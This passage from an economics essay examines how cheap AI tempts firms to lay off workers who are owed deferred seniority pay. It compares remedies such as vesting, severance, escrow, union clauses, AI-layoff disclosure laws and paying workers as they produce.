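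Cheap AI weakens this protection by removing the firm's reason to keep younger workers. A 30-year-old in the running example earns $80,000 and produces $100,000, so dismissing him would normally cost the firm $20,000 a year. If an AI system can do his job for $30,000, dismissing him saves $50,000. The firm can then close the whole department, treating every age alike, and avoid paying any of the balances. The federal law also only covers workers from age 40, so a worker who joined at 25 has built up a balance of $300,000 before it protects him.

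### Faster vesting

Vesting can protect shares, bonuses and pension credits. The employee in the earlier example lost his job after eighteen months and kept 1,000 of his 4,000 shares because they vested yearly. With monthly vesting, he would have kept 1,500, in proportion to the time he worked. But he would also keep vested shares if the firm fired him for shirking, so vested pay gives him no further reason to work hard.

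A firm can avoid this problem by vesting shares early only when it lays off a worker through no fault of his own. Vesting all 4,000 shares would give him 2,500 he hasn't yet earned, which could make the firm keep people it no longer needs. Vesting in proportion to time served, as Oracle's former employees requested, compensates him only for past work. The firm could still get around the rule by describing a layoff as a dismissal for poor performance, or by granting fewer shares. Faster vesting also doesn't protect seniority wages or promotion, where no asset builds up in the worker's name.

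### Severance that matches the balance

Severance can protect seniority wages if the contract sets the right amounts. Neumark and Stock describe the correct payment as the present value of the worker's remaining wages minus that of his remaining marginal product, or zero if the difference is negative. In the running example, this would be $200,000 after ten years, $400,000 after twenty, $200,000 after thirty and nothing at retirement. Unlike ordinary severance, the payment would peak in mid-career.

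Such a schedule would be complicated. Nobody observes marginal product directly, so the two sides would have to agree on the amounts at the start and accept that they might be wrong. Balan notes that severance is limited in practice, and that a worker who finds a better job can't simply ask for the unpaid part of his bond.

The promise costs the firm nothing until it dismisses someone. As the example of the $30,000 AI system showed, it would remove the extra profit from breaking the promise without blocking a replacement that makes economic sense.

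To avoid paying severance, a firm might invent misconduct or make the job so unpleasant that the worker resigns. An arbitrator could settle disputes over misconduct, but a bankrupt firm may be unable to pay the award. Workers could abuse the contract too. A worker who wants to leave anyway has a strong reason to get himself laid off instead of resigning if the severance is $400,000.

Current legal proposals are much more modest. New York's legislature has passed the No Severance Ultimatums Act, which was expected to reach the governor before the end of 2026, according to Littler's *New York Legislature Advances New Restrictions on Severance Agreements*. It would apply when an employer asks a departing worker to give up legal claims in return for severance. The worker would get time to consider the agreement and a period in which to revoke it, according to WilmerHale's *New York Employment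 Law Developments to Watch* (2026). That may help him bargain, but the act wouldn't tie severance to his deferred balance.

### Why escrow is expensive

The worker would be safer still if an outside party held his deferred balance in escrow, because he could then collect it even if the firm failed. Neumark and Stock thought the sums might be "prohibitively large", even for big employers. The balance peaks at $400,000, more than three times the worker's $120,000 salary. A firm with 100 workers spread evenly across career stages would need $20 million in escrow, twice its yearly wage bill.

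The firm doesn't have to find all this money out of profit, since it pays its younger workers $20,000 a year less than they produce. If it put that difference into escrow every year, the account would always match the balance. But the firm would lose the use of the money. If the account earned 4% in safe investments and the firm could earn 10% by investing in its own business, it would give up 6% of $20 million, or $1.2 million a year. That is $12,000 per worker.

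In the earlier example, trust was worth $15,000 per worker a year, so escrow would cost four-fifths of the benefit of the bargain. If the difference in returns were 7.5 percentage points, it would cost the entire benefit. A firm that had already spent the money it held back would be worse off, because it would have to raise the $20 million at once.

Smaller balances would make escrow more affordable. Having $100,000 at stake is enough to deter the worker from shirking, so a firm could cap each balance there. The account for 100 workers would then hold at most $10 million and cost at most $6,000 per worker a year.

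The contract must also specify who gets the money if the firm fires a worker for shirking. If the firm gets it back, it can gain up to $400,000 by falsely accusing a worker. If the money goes to his colleagues or to charity instead, the worker loses just as much when he is fired for shirking, but the firm gains nothing from a false accusation. Pension funding rules already work somewhat like escrow, but only for the benefits workers have earned so far.

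### Unions and works councils

Few recruits could win such terms alone, but a union can negotiate them for a whole workforce and take the employer to arbitration if it breaks them, as the West Coast dockworkers' union could under its 1960 agreement. A clause on AI could require notice before the employer introduces a system, guarantee the jobs of existing staff, or tie severance to the deferred pay each worker is still owed. Job guarantees give the most protection but are also the most expensive option, because the firm has to keep paying people whose work a machine can do for less.

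The main weakness of a union clause is that it expires too soon. Union contracts usually last a few years, but a worker whose balance of deferred pay is at its peak needs twenty more years to collect it. The firm can wait for the contract to expire or move work to non-union sites. Unions may also put existing members ahead of other workers, as happened to the partially registered dockworkers.

In much of Europe, employees can elect a works council, which the employer must inform and consult about major changes. Stan reports that a revised European Union directive will require consultation before AI-related layoffs and impose financial penalties on employers that don't comply. Consultation gives staff a chance to test the employer's claims about an AI system before they lose their jobs. But it doesn't by itself entitle them to money, and the employer can usually go ahead with the layoffs afterward.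 German works councils have more power, because in large layoffs they can demand a "social plan", which typically includes severance, though the amounts tend to rise with length of service.

American companies' efforts to reassure staff about AI are mostly voluntary. Stan mentions the syrup maker Torani, which has gone 103 years without a layoff. That record is good evidence of how the company behaves, but it doesn't give employees a claim they could enforce in court.

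### Laws on disclosing AI layoffs

Several American states now want employers to disclose when AI is behind a layoff. Most have done this by adding to the advance notices that large employers must already file under WARN laws. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) describes the rules in three states and a bill in Congress. New York's legislature has also passed a separate reporting bill (*Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, The Post-Journal, 2026), and its sponsors were still asking the governor to sign it in late August (*Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, New York State Senate, 2026).

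| Measure | What employers must do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York's layoff-notice form | State whether layoffs are related to AI | In use since 2025 |
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | Address in layoff notices whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technology | In force since October 2026 |
| California's SB 951 | Add information about AI to layoff notices | Signed in September 2026, takes effect in July 2027 |
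| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Report each year on how AI affects their workforce, if they have more than 50 employees | Passed in June 2026, unsigned in late August |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor | Still a bill in December 2026 |

These measures don't directly protect any of the deferred balance. They could make firms more concerned about their reputations by helping recruits see which employers replace people with AI. But in the first year of New York's rule, no employer filed a notice citing AI, even though employers nationally were blaming it for tens of thousands of job cuts. Some of those cuts were only planned, and many were in other states. Still, firms seem more willing to cite AI in announcements than on an official form. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that the form's checkbox would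 accomplish little without clear guidance.

California's law became weaker in the legislature. An early version, described by the law firm Ogletree Deakins, required 90 days' notice when AI eliminated the jobs of 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. The final law leaves the existing thresholds, penalties and 60-day notice period unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. It applies only when AI "wholly or substantially" causes the job losses, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). An employer could therefore argue that weak demand was the main cause, or cut jobs in groups too small to require notice. Where notice does apply, the worker in year 20 would collect about $3,300 of his $400,000 by staying on the payroll for 60 more days.

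California's governor also signed SB 947 the same day, and it could matter more for deferred pay. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with other evidence. A worker who forfeits his balance when fired for shirking would need some protection of this kind in case software wrongly flags him.

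Some federal bills would instead help workers after they lose their jobs. Senator Ron Wyden's bill would double unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Supporters quoted in the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) say his bill would tax the AI industry to pay for training and a stronger safety net. Such benefits could replace part of the income workers lose when AI lowers the value of their work, a loss firms have little reason to insure. But the bills would not deter firms from breaking their promises to workers, because a firm that did so would pay no more than one that didn't.

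### Paying people as they produce

A worker who receives the full value of his work each year has no deferred balance to lose. In the running example, the firm would pay him $100,000 a year throughout his career. If he needs help to save, it could pay him $80,000 a year for the first twenty years and put the other $20,000 each year into a portable account in his name. By year 20 he would own $400,000 plus interest, and the firm could not take it back.

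He would also keep that money if the firm caught him shirking. If he could earn $100,000 elsewhere, dismissal would cost him nothing, so the firm would have to motivate him another way, such as by paying more than the market rate or linking his pay to his performance.

Performance pay requires the firm to measure output much more precisely. To deter shirking with deferred pay, it only has to check now and then that each person meets a minimum standard. Frederiksen and Manchester model a career in two halves, in which the firm does better by deferring pay if

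m > c/2 + B

Here m is the cost of measuring exactly what the worker produces in each half, c is the cost of checking whether he meets a minimum standard in the first half, and B is a constant. If AI monitoring lowers m, immediate pay becomes more attractive.

The change seems to have taken the financial firm in the study a lot of time and staff. From 1980 to 1982 the firm rated only 5% to 10% of its managers, down from more than 80%, apparently while it built a new system. When it resumed ratings, it gave more low scores than before. It also increased the proportion of senior managers, perhaps because closer assessment took more of their time.

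Performance pay exposes workers to more risk as well. Bonuses at this firm varied widely, with an average of about $9,500 among those who received one and a standard deviation of nearly $16,000. If AI halved the market value of someone's work, pay that followed his output would fall at once. A portable account would cover only part of his loss. If the worker in year 20 could then earn only $60,000 a year, he would earn $800,000 less by retirement than at his old market wage, which is twice what he had saved.

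Higher starting pay also has to let the firm recover the cost of training. The firm could safely give the junior in the earlier example the $15,000 a year that it defers. If it also gave him the $25,000 that pays for his training, it would bear that cost itself and might stop training him. Firms could instead pay or train people early and make them repay some of the cost if they leave. But New York will restrict many of these "stay-or-pay" terms from 19 December 2026, WilmerHale reports. Such terms can trap workers in bad jobs, but without them a recruit with no savings may be able to pay for training only by accepting low wages.

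Start-ups often grant shares because they don't have the cash for full salaries, so many of them could not afford to pay people as they produce. An older firm would have to pay for two systems at once. Suppose the firm with 100 workers pays all new recruits $100,000 a year but keeps its promises to existing staff. It no longer has recruits' withheld pay to help fund the $120,000 wages of its older workers. After twenty years, half its staff earn $100,000 and half earn $120,000, but everyone produces $100,000, so the firm pays out $1 million a year more than its workers produce. The excess totals $20 million over the forty-year transition, which equals the deferred pay the firm owed when the transition began.

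A firm that stopped hiring because of AI would run into the same shortfall without changing anyone's pay. After twenty years without recruits, its remaining 50 workers would all be in the second half of their careers, and their wages would exceed their output by $1 million a year. The firm would have to cover this from savings or from what it gained by using AI.
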